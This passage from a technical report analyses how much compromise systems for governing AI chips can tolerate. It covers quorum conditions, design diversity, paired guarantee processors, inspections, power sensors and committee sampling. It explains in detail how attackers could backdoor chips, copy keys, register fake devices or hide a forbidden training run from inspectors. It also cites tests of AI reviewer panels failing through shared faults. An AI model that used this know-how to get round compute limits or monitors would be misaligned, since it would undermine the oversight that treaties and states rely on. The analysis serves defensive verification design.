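If no three listed sets cover the network, at least one server is in none of them, and that server is honest. If A and B had both accepted, it would have sent "keep" to A and "delete" to B, which an honest server never does. So A and B cannot both have accepted.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, applied the idea to stored data. They call the list a fail-prone system, and mention servers with identical hardware and software, or under one administration, as likely to fail together. One of their examples, a database of public-key certificates signed by an authority, closely resembles a register of chip keys. A faulty server cannot alter a signed certificate, but it can hide that the authority has revoked one. They prove that their method works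 for signed data if and only if no three listed sets together include every server. For unsigned data, the condition is that no four sets do, because a reader also has to rule out values that the faulty servers invented.

A list can describe threats that a single number cannot. Suppose that 100 register servers use four designs, one with 40 servers and three with 20 each, and that an attacker could take over any one design plus up to six other servers. Any three such sets together contain at most 40 + 20 + 20 + 18 = 98 servers, so the condition holds. The network could tolerate 46 compromised servers if they included all 40 of the largest design, whereas a vote that only counts servers can tolerate at most 33.

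The guarantee holds only if the compromised servers all fall within one of the sets on the list. An ordinary vote could tolerate 27 compromised servers spread evenly over the four designs, but this guarantee would not cover them. The list itself would be wrong if two of the designs shared a component that nobody had noticed.

*Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) applies the three-set condition to a network of two groups, each with its own limit on compromised members. Suppose two rival blocs run 50 servers each. If everyone knew that at most 16 of bloc A's servers were compromised, the network could tolerate the compromise of all 50 of bloc B's, because any three sets on the list would together contain at most 48 of A's servers. But if each bloc suspects the other, the list has to include "all of A" and "all of B". Those two sets cover the network, so neither the three-set nor the two-set condition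 holds. Meeting either condition would require some servers to belong to parties outside the two blocs.

Lists can also slow voting. Mizrahi and Wattenhofer prove that, under the three-set condition, some lists require protocols that never err to send more data, by a factor that grows with the cube root of the number of nodes. That would matter for long files, but hardly for a register of short keys.

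### How many designs are enough?

Suppose that m designs have equal shares of the servers, and that a flaw may take out any one design completely. Under the one-third limit, three failing sets must not cover all the servers, so m must be at least four. With three designs, a single flaw would take out exactly a third of the servers, and the limit requires that fewer than a third fail. Under the one-half limit, two failing sets must not cover all the servers, so three designs are enough. To survive the failure of d designs, a network needs 3d + 1 designs under the one-third limit and 2d + 1 under the one-half limit.

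Three designs would be enough for the landmark servers that check a chip's location, because those servers can tolerate any dishonest minority. Three would be enough for voting servers with counter modules only if each server and its module came from different makers. If one flaw breaks both a server and its module, then t = f in the condition n ≥ 2f + t + 1, and four designs are necessary again.

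The designs also have to differ in whatever might fail. Four processors from four companies count as one design if they share a faulty firmware library, or if one foundry makes them all and someone there plants a backdoor.

Using more chip designs makes the register harder to corrupt, because an attacker needs flaws in several of them. It also makes a compute limit easier to escape, because a flaw in any one design is enough if the attacker can get enough chips of that design. The table assumes that each design has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, a figure chosen only for illustration.

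| Designs in equal shares | Designs that may fail (one-third limit) | Chance that too many fail for the register | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 19% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 40% |

If a network equivalent to 20 million H100s were split evenly among ten chip designs, a flaw in one design would affect the equivalent of two million H100s. That is more than 60 times the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The industry would need more than 625 designs to prevent any single one from supplying enough chips for the run, so the variety has to be inside each device.

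### Two processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie propose pairing guarantee processors, with two blocs each designing and making one to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one then achieves nothing unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. If the security parts added 5% to a chip's cost, Aarne and Petrie expect that duplicating them would raise this to perhaps 10%.

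If each processor had an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, both would be flawed in only 0.25% of cases. But the processors share a specification, so a loophole in it would get past both. They also sit in one enclosure, and an owner who opens it and rewires the part that compares their outputs defeats both at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs, so that the owner has to open them all.

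Pairing also makes sabotage easier. When both processors must agree, an attacker needs to control both to pass a forbidden job but only one to stop a permitted one. A bloc could build in a secret trigger that makes its processor disagree, and use it to lock its rival's chips in a crisis. Three processors deciding by majority vote would tolerate one sabotaged processor but cost more.

Session keys also pose a practical difficulty. Guarantee processors generate them randomly for encrypted links, so two processors working separately would generate different ones. They would have to combine their random numbers into a key that both could check. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this kind of integration for later work.

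Another option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each would then want its enclosures to be as hard to open as possible, and would have no access to the chips inside the enclosures whose weaknesses it knew. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

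### Random assignment and independent testing

Random assignment makes a bad batch less useful to whoever planted it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each buyer a random selection of devices, and sending guarantee processors from each production line to randomly chosen test sites. Suppose a state buys a tenth of the world's output. If it could choose its chips, it would need 32,000 backdoored chips for the 90-day run. With random assignment, about 320,000 would have to be backdoored, because nine in ten would go to other buyers. Testers who examined one chip in 1,000 would then select about 320 backdoored chips instead of 32.

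This does nothing against a backdoor in the design, which every chip carries wherever it goes. Nor does it help much against model theft.

Independent testing addresses design flaws more directly, but testers may not recognise a flaw when they see it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and they expect subtle flaws in physical defences to be even harder to find. They recommend that someone other than the manufacturer do the testing, that overseers from the main blocs be present in the factory, and that intelligence agencies be invited to try to corrupt production. They describe these measures as several "largely independent layers", since an attacker would have to corrupt factory machines, the random assignment and a test site. However, one well-placed agency could try to corrupt all three.

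The practical details of testing chips are also unsettled. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, considers how a group of strangers could agree that a batch of security chips is sound. A buyer's own tests would not convince anyone else, because the buyer might be colluding with the manufacturer. In the proposed scheme, the manufacturer registers every chip, a public random draw picks some for destruction, and a second draw assigns the rest to buyers. But once a chip has been destroyed, it is hard to prove what the tester found, so a dishonest tester could make false accusations. A lazy tester could approve every chip without checking. Slipping in chips with known backdoors would expose lazy testers, but the manufacturer would have to make backdoored chips on purpose. The workshop did not produce a finished protocol.

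### How much patching can repair

A firmware flaw is the easiest kind to repair, because the signers can issue a new version. But an attacker can leave its own chips on the old version until that version expires, and compare the two to find the flaw. That could give it nearly 90 days, about as long as the forbidden run takes. A faster rollout is also risky, because a faulty patch would reach every chip at once. Frank and colleagues cite the failures that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

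A patch also does not invalidate private keys that attackers have already copied. Revoking the keys of every chip of that design would shut out law-abiding owners too, and no one could verify that a remote request for new keys came from a genuine chip.

Hardware flaws are usually permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing a quarter of a network of 20 million would cost $150 billion. States would be tempted to keep using the flawed chips and rely on other checks.

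### Checking from outside the chips

Baker and colleagues plan for those other checks from the start. Their working paper, from the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. They argue that AI chips are a poor foundation for trust between rival states, because chipmakers put speed before security and the state doing the checking may not trust the supply chain. They propose six layers of verification, each of which rests on different assumptions and could in principle check everything by itself.

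| Layer | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip signs records of the work it has done | The hardware has no backdoor or permanent flaw, and the owner cannot copy its keys |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the owner's declaration | The taps cover the important links and can read or reproduce the traffic, and nobody has tampered with them |
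| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Sensors estimate total work, and a separate cluster repeats random parts of the declared work | Measurements are precise enough, owners cannot fake declared work, and the separate cluster is sound |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Someone who knows is willing and able to talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | The people involved cannot all lie convincingly |
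| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | At least one agency can penetrate the project |

Baker and colleagues count flexHEG as a kind of network tap, because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. A tap further from the chip, such as one on the cables between server racks, would be easier to add to existing data centres but would capture less. Tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts.

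Power sensors are easier to install but less precise. If 100,000 H100s operate for a year, a 10% measurement error could hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip methods suit agreements where a small amount of undeclared work does little harm.

Sensors also can't show whether the declared work took place as described, so the layer needs recomputation. Inspectors would re-run random segments of a declared training run and compare the results. They would do this on a small cluster that they supply and operate, and the owner of the data would limit how much information could leave it.

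If the separate cluster used the same model of chip as the data centre, one backdoor could affect both. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on the inspectors' own hardware, or comparing the results of devices from different suppliers, which would expose backdoors that the suppliers had not coordinated. Inspectors could also avoid trusting the original chip by simulating it in software, but one of the interviewees estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times, which limits this method to very small tests.

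Rival states could also avoid relying on a processor that both must trust by each bringing its own. A tap from state B would record hashes of the traffic in state A's data centre, and A would use an optical splitter to copy everything the tap sent out and confirm that only hashes had left. Later, B would choose some of the hashes at random, and A would have to supply the matching data in a sealed room, where both states' computers would repeat the work. If a fast but untrusted chip did the recomputation, it would receive the inputs but not the claimed result, so it could not copy the answer.

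This arrangement replaces a jointly trusted chip with simpler parts, such as splitters, that both sides can take apart. It still assumes that no data leaves by a route the taps miss, such as radio signals or the power supply, and that the two states' computers do not share a flaw. The taps also cannot record traffic in undeclared data centres.

### When the layers fail together

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work is described accurately, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. If checks on declared data centres catch 99% of violations but searches find only 60% of hidden data centres, a careful cheater will build a hidden one and face a 60%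 chance of detection.

Several layers can support one another within each task. If six layers each miss a violation 30% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.3^6, or about 0.07%. If there is also a 5% chance of something that defeats all six, the chance that they all miss it rises about 70-fold, to about 5.1%.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) measured the effect of shared faults on panels of three AI reviewers, in which two votes were enough for a decision. Across 450 unsafe tasks for each type of fault, the panels failed at most 1.3% of the time when the reviewers had no fault in common, and between 82% and 99.6% of the time when they shared one, for example in a tool they all used.

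The figures also show that multiplying failure rates is valid when the rates are measured with the shared fault present. With a shared fault in computation, one reviewer failed on 75% of the tasks and another on 71%. Multiplying the two gives 53%, and both in fact failed together on 52%, so their failures were almost independent once the fault was present. Multiplying is a mistake when the rates are averaged over occasions with and without the fault.

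The same applies to inspections. Suppose that taps and power sensors depend on the same inspectors, and that there is a 10% chance that the inspected state has bribed them. If it has, each layer misses a violation 95% of the time, and otherwise 1% of the time. Each layer's average miss rate is then 10.4%, and multiplying the two averages gives 1.1%. The correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

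0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 9.0%

Adding a third layer that relied on the same inspectors would reduce this figure only to 8.6%, whereas a whistleblower programme run by someone else would halve it to 4.5%, even if the programme missed half of all violations.

The six layers are therefore not fully independent. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants all fail if a violator uses a small group of loyal, closely watched staff. Network taps and power sensors may share inspectors, suppliers and a recomputation cluster. These technical checks also depend on knowing where the data centres are.

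Some connections between layers work against the attacker. Tampering with chips or corrupting a factory takes people, and Baker and colleagues point out that any of them might talk. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, a team of ten has about a 10% chance of exposure and a team of 300 has about a 95% chance. The published lists of core contributors to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini range from 85 to 712 people, which gives some idea of how many might know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues expect that AI could reduce the number by automating engineering work, which would weaken all the checks that rely on people at the same time.

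## How should the tolerated amount of compromise be defined?

The limits discussed so far are expressed as numbers of voting servers, signing keys, chips, landmark servers or chip designs. A government that wanted to write a tolerated amount of compromise into a treaty would have to choose among these units, and the published proposals for governed chips give little guidance on the choice.

### Standards in existing proposals

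*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* comes closest to stating a tolerance. One of its goals is to prevent a secret project by a non-state group with about $1 billion to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. The 10,000-chip threshold is an absolute number rather than a fraction, so it amounts to 1% of a fleet of one million chips but 0.05% of a fleet of 20 million.

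Other works set their standard by the scale of the violation. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and accept that smaller violations may be indistinguishable from statistical noise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspecting a random sample of chips to detect tampering with "large numbers" of them, but does not specify a number.

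Two more sources base their definitions on cost. Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG system is secure enough if, for most actors in most circumstances, circumventing it costs more than they would gain. Similarly, Ansari says that cheating should cost companies and well-funded non-state groups more than complying. For states, Ansari requires only that tampering leave evidence inspectors can find.

None of these standards is a share of the fleet. Other proposals may define one, including the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, so those would need to be checked before claiming that no proposal does. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the one-third rule, n ≥ 3f + 1, to a system that combines several AI components, some of which may misbehave, but not to chips.

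Researchers have not treated the question as an open problem either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists 15 research questions about verifying and securing computing power. Several are about how secure tamper protection is, but none is about how many compromised chips a scheme could tolerate. The paper does note that some mechanisms assume nobody has tampered with the hardware.

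The nearest follow-up, a project in Petrie and Aarne's plan for further work, would combine the logs of many guarantee processors using a protocol that tolerates hardware failures. A basic version would take about four person-years. The team would also study what happens when some logged operations are false, but only "if there is time".

### A definition

The definition proposed here is this report's own. A statement about tolerance should name seven things:

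1. the decision, such as changing a rule or admitting a chip to the register;
2. the property that must hold, such as "no forged rule takes effect";
3. the adversary and its budget;
4. the unit that measures compromise, and the weight of each item;
5. the assumptions about message timing and about which parts are trustworthy;
6. the time window;
7. the accepted probability of failure.

The tolerance is then the largest amount t such that an adversary who compromises any set of items totaling at most t has no more than the accepted probability of making the property fail during the window. If every item counts as one, the subversion threshold is t + 1.

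The words "whichever items" make this a worst-case measure. If all the data in a cluster passes through one chip, the tolerance of the cluster's FLOP count is zero, even though an attacker who picked a chip at random would probably pick a different one.

For a rule change that needs signatures from five of seven states, a complete statement might read: "An attacker that can steal keys but cannot coerce governments cannot approve a rule change alone if it holds at most four of the seven keys in any 90-day period, assuming that chips check signatures correctly." The tolerance depends on the property, and it falls from four keys to two if the property is that no two conflicting rules pass.

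The property can also allow a margin. Shavit accepts that inspections reliably catch only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because models improve slowly with extra computation and a smaller overshoot may matter little.

The probability of failure has two parts, the chance that the attacker compromises more than t items and the chance that the property fails even though the attacker has compromised t or fewer. For a signature check, the second part is only the tiny chance of a forged signature, but it can be large when a scheme relies on random sampling. The sum of the two parts must stay below the accepted probability of failure.

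### One attack in five units

Suppose a fleet has one million chips and 250 owners. The 150 large owners hold 990,000 new chips of four designs, in 13,750 racks of 72. Each rack has one secure enclosure and one guarantee processor. The 100 small owners have 100 chips each, all of an older design that runs at half the speed, and each chip has its own guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues allow for both arrangements. An attacker finds a flaw in the older design and takes over all 10,000 of those chips.

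| Unit | Compromised | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% |
| Chips | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Chip designs | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Owners | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| Guarantee processors and their keys | 10,000 | 23,750 | 42% |

This attacker would be well past the one-third limit if each owner's chips shared one vote on changes to the register, but far below it if each chip had its own vote. Its share of the votes doesn't determine whether it could train a forbidden model. Its 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even if they worked together efficiently.

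An attack on the racks reverses the order, since breaking 139 enclosures would give an attacker 10,008 chips, again 1% of the fleet, but only 0.6% of the guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne point out that large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip closely, but that an attacker who defeats one gets several chips at once.

The tolerated amount of compromise should be measured in whatever the attacker needs more of to break the property. For a vote or a signature rule, that is votes. For a compute limit, it is computing power multiplied by time. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, which an attacker could get from 32,000 H100s in 90 days or 7,900 in a year. For the shared FLOP count, the unit is chips that sit between a source and the output, and for a backdoor, it is designs.

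The way votes are weighted also creates incentives. Votes in proportion to computing power would give control of the register to whichever state or company bought the most chips. One vote per owner would reward companies for splitting into subsidiaries, and one vote per chip would reward anyone who could register chips that don't exist.

### Fake and cloned identities

John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), described a participant that joins a network under many names. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can rule this out only under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal resources.

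Suppose an attacker has compromised 20,000 chips in a fleet of one million, or 2%. If it can also add 470,000 nonexistent chips to the register, it controls 490,000 of 1.47 million entries, which is exactly one third. A rule that tolerated "fewer than a third of registered devices" would then fail, even though the attacker had compromised no more real chips.

Copied keys, by contrast, make the count understate the compromise. If 1,000 ungoverned machines sign with one chip's key, the register still shows one compromised device.

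A device count is therefore meaningful only if each entry corresponds to one physical chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving each chip a unique identity based on a private key or on quirks of its hardware. It rates this as highly feasible within one to three years, and warns that ordinary serial numbers would not withstand an attacker. Whoever certifies the keys would be the central authority Douceur describes, so rival states would have to run that service jointly or check one another's lists.

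Random picks from the register expose invented chips as well as missing ones. If 470,000 of 1.47 million entries were fake, ten picks would include at least one fake with 98% probability.

A remote alternative is to make devices prove that they have real computing power. Reuel and colleagues suggest setting a data centre a computing puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time. The chips have to work on it simultaneously, because otherwise one machine could answer for many identities in turn, as Douceur had already pointed out. The puzzle measures computing power and cannot count chips exactly, because a chip three times as fast as the slowest permitted model could pass for three of them.

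### Random committees

FlexHEG chips do not vote, and PBFT needs too many messages for a whole fleet to run it. Some blockchain networks reduce the number of messages by choosing a small committee at random to decide for everyone.

A committee of 100 that runs PBFT fails if 34 or more of its members are compromised. If a share s of the fleet is compromised, the probability of drawing such a committee is

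P = Σ C(100, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(100 − k), summed from k = 34 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 100. The table also gives the result for a committee of 1,000, which fails with 334 compromised members.

| Share of fleet compromised | Committee of 100 fails | Committee of 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.074% (1 in 1,360) | about 2 in 10^23 |
| 25% | 2.8% (1 in 36) | about 2 in a billion |
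| 30% | 22% | 1.1% |

All three shares are below one third, so the fleet as a whole would satisfy the classical limit. A committee can still fail through an unlucky draw, and each new draw adds to the risk. With weekly committees of 100, the chance of at least one bad committee in a year is 3.8% if 20% of the fleet is compromised, and 77% if 25% is. A planner who accepted only a one-in-a-million chance of a bad committee per draw would have to set the tolerance at about 14.5% of the fleet. Larger committees allow a tolerance much closer to one third, but ten times as many members need 100 times as many messages.

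The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot influence or predict the draw, and that the committee finishes its work before the attacker can target its members. The result also depends on which unit has an equal chance of being drawn. In the fleet with 250 owners, an average of one committee member in 100 would be compromised if every chip had the same chance, compared with 42 in 100 if every guarantee processor did.

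### Compromise builds up over time

An attacker that steals one key a year will eventually hold enough to reach any threshold. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies an attacker that moves from machine to machine like a virus. It may eventually compromise every machine, but it controls only a limited share at any moment because machines keep recovering. Castro and Liskov later built this idea into PBFT by regularly restarting each server from trusted code. The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the servers are compromised within one short window.

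The effect on signing keys is large. Suppose seven states hold one key each, a thief has an independent 2% chance of copying each key every quarter, and three stolen keys are enough to get conflicting rules signed.

- If the states replace all their keys every quarter, the thief has to steal three in the same quarter. The chance of this is 0.026% per quarter, or 0.5% over five years.
- If they never replace the keys, each key has a 33% chance of being in the thief's hands after five years, and the chance that at least three are is 43%.

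Replacing a stolen key helps only if the attacker also loses the access it used to steal the key. An attacker that used a software flaw can return the next day unless the flaw has been fixed. A flaw shared by all seven offices would also let the attacker steal all their keys at once, which no refresh schedule can prevent.

A state can send a server a clean copy of its software, but it cannot remotely repair a chip's cut-open enclosure. The window for an opened chip therefore lasts until an inspector finds the damage or the chip goes out of use.

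An attacker that accumulates tampered chips slowly risks being caught before it has enough. A small workshop that opens 100 chips a day needs 320 days to reach 32,000. If inspectors select 100 chips at random from a fleet of one million at the end of each quarter, they will select an average of 0.9 tampered chips after the first quarter, 1.8 after the second and 2.7 after the third. By then, the chance that they have selected at least one is 99.5%. However, an attacker that could open all its chips in a few days might finish an 85-day run between two quarterly visits. Sampling on a rolling basis, as Shavit suggests, would remove the gap between visits, and inspecting about one chip a day would take the same number of inspections.

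### How much protection a budget buys

The cost test that Petrie and Aarne propose can set the adversary's budget, the third item in the definition. If the $1 billion project from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has to buy its chips at $30,000 each, the money left over limits what it can spend on breaking them. The table ignores the cost of buildings and electricity.

| Length of a 10^26 FLOP run | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Left to break each chip |
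|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | $960 million | $1,250 |
| 289 days | 10,000 | $300 million | $70,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | $237 million | $97,000 |

Protection that costs $2,000 per chip to defeat would stop this group from finishing in 90 days but not in a year. So a cost threshold needs a time window, as does a threshold based on the number of chips. An attacker that already owned its chips could spend more on defeating the protection, about $31,000 per chip even for the 90-day run.

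Defenders have much less money per chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. A 5% increase on a $30,000 chip is $1,500, which would have to pay for a defence that costs more than $97,000 to break.

The test is weakest when a small attack can bring a large gain. A cost of $97,000, or even $10 million, would not deter a thief who needs to open only one device to copy a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. Cost per chip is also a poor measure for a software flaw that costs $50 million to find and almost nothing to use on each additional chip. A government that thought a forbidden model would decide a war might not be deterred by any cost.

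The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for imperfect but useful verification, though Petrie and Aarne offer it as one and credit impromptu inspections with making cheating harder. The convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

### A specification for a million chips

The table applies the definition to the fleet with 250 owners, assuming that seven states govern it. Rule changes need five signatures. Each state runs one of the seven register servers, and changing the register takes five votes. Every large city has seven landmark servers, four of which must confirm a chip's location. The accepted probabilities are illustrative. Three of them are based on the assumption, also illustrative, that each key or server has an independent 2% chance of compromise per quarter.

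| Decision | Property | Adversary | Unit | Window | Tolerance | Accepted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule | No forged or conflicting rule, and honest states can still pass one | Thieves or two hostile states | States' keys | 90 days, then new keys | 2 of 7 | 0.1% a year |
| Admit a chip to the register | All honest copies match, and changes still go through | Hackers or two hostile states | Register servers | 90 days, then a clean restart | 2 of 7 | 0.1% a year |
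| Add up a run's work | No more than 1% of it goes uncounted | An owner who controls the cables | Chips in the run | The run and any restarts | 1 | None achievable against this adversary |
| Confirm a location | Distant chips fail and honest chips pass | Three hostile operators per city | Landmark servers | 90 days, then a clean restart | 3 of 7 in each city | 0.1% a year across 40 cities |
| Keep runs below 10^26 FLOP | No hidden run reaches the limit | A covert project with $1 billion | H100-days | The length of the run | 2.9 million | 1% per attempt |

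The first row assumes that honest states never sign two drafts with the same version number. The second allows for late messages and does not rely on tamper-resistant modules, since a hostile state may break its own. No more than two of the seven servers may share a design, so the states need at least four designs. The fourth row assumes that every chip's key remains inside the chip.

The 0.1% in the first two rows applies when all seven states start honest. If one is hostile from the beginning, it counts as one of the two compromises the group can tolerate. The chance that at least two of the other six keys or servers are compromised in the same quarter is then 0.57%, or 2.3% over a year. A group that expected a hostile member from the start would need more members, faster key replacement or better protection for each key.

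The third row is the weak one. Its tolerance of one chip assumes signed logs, central approval of cluster layouts, at least two separate paths from every source to the output, and auditors who compare the totals from two chips. Under the published decentralised design the tolerance is zero, because one compromised chip can carry a model across a restart. Even with all the extra measures, two compromised chips and a hidden cable can join two clusters. Inspectors who checked 300 chips a quarter would have a 0.06% chance of selecting either compromised chip.

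That is why the fifth row has to rely on inspections instead of the count. It assumes that inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips a quarter on a rolling basis, that they notice tampering half the time, and that the attacker can't reseal enclosures undetectably. Inspectors would then miss a 90-day run with 32,000 tampered chips, or a year-long run with 7,900, less than 1% of the time.

These tolerances range from 43% of the landmark servers in a city, through 29% of the keys and 3.2% of the fleet's computing power for 90 days, down to one chip in a million. A single percentage for the whole network would have to be the lowest of these to hold for every decision.

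The fifth row also has to cover all sources of hidden computation together. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations in several places can add up to a large one. An attacker could get a third of the 2.9 million H100-days from 10,700 tampered chips, a third from 10,700 smuggled chips, and a third by hiding 1.1% of the fleet's recorded working time in measurement error. A separate limit of 2.9 million H100-days for each source would not catch this.
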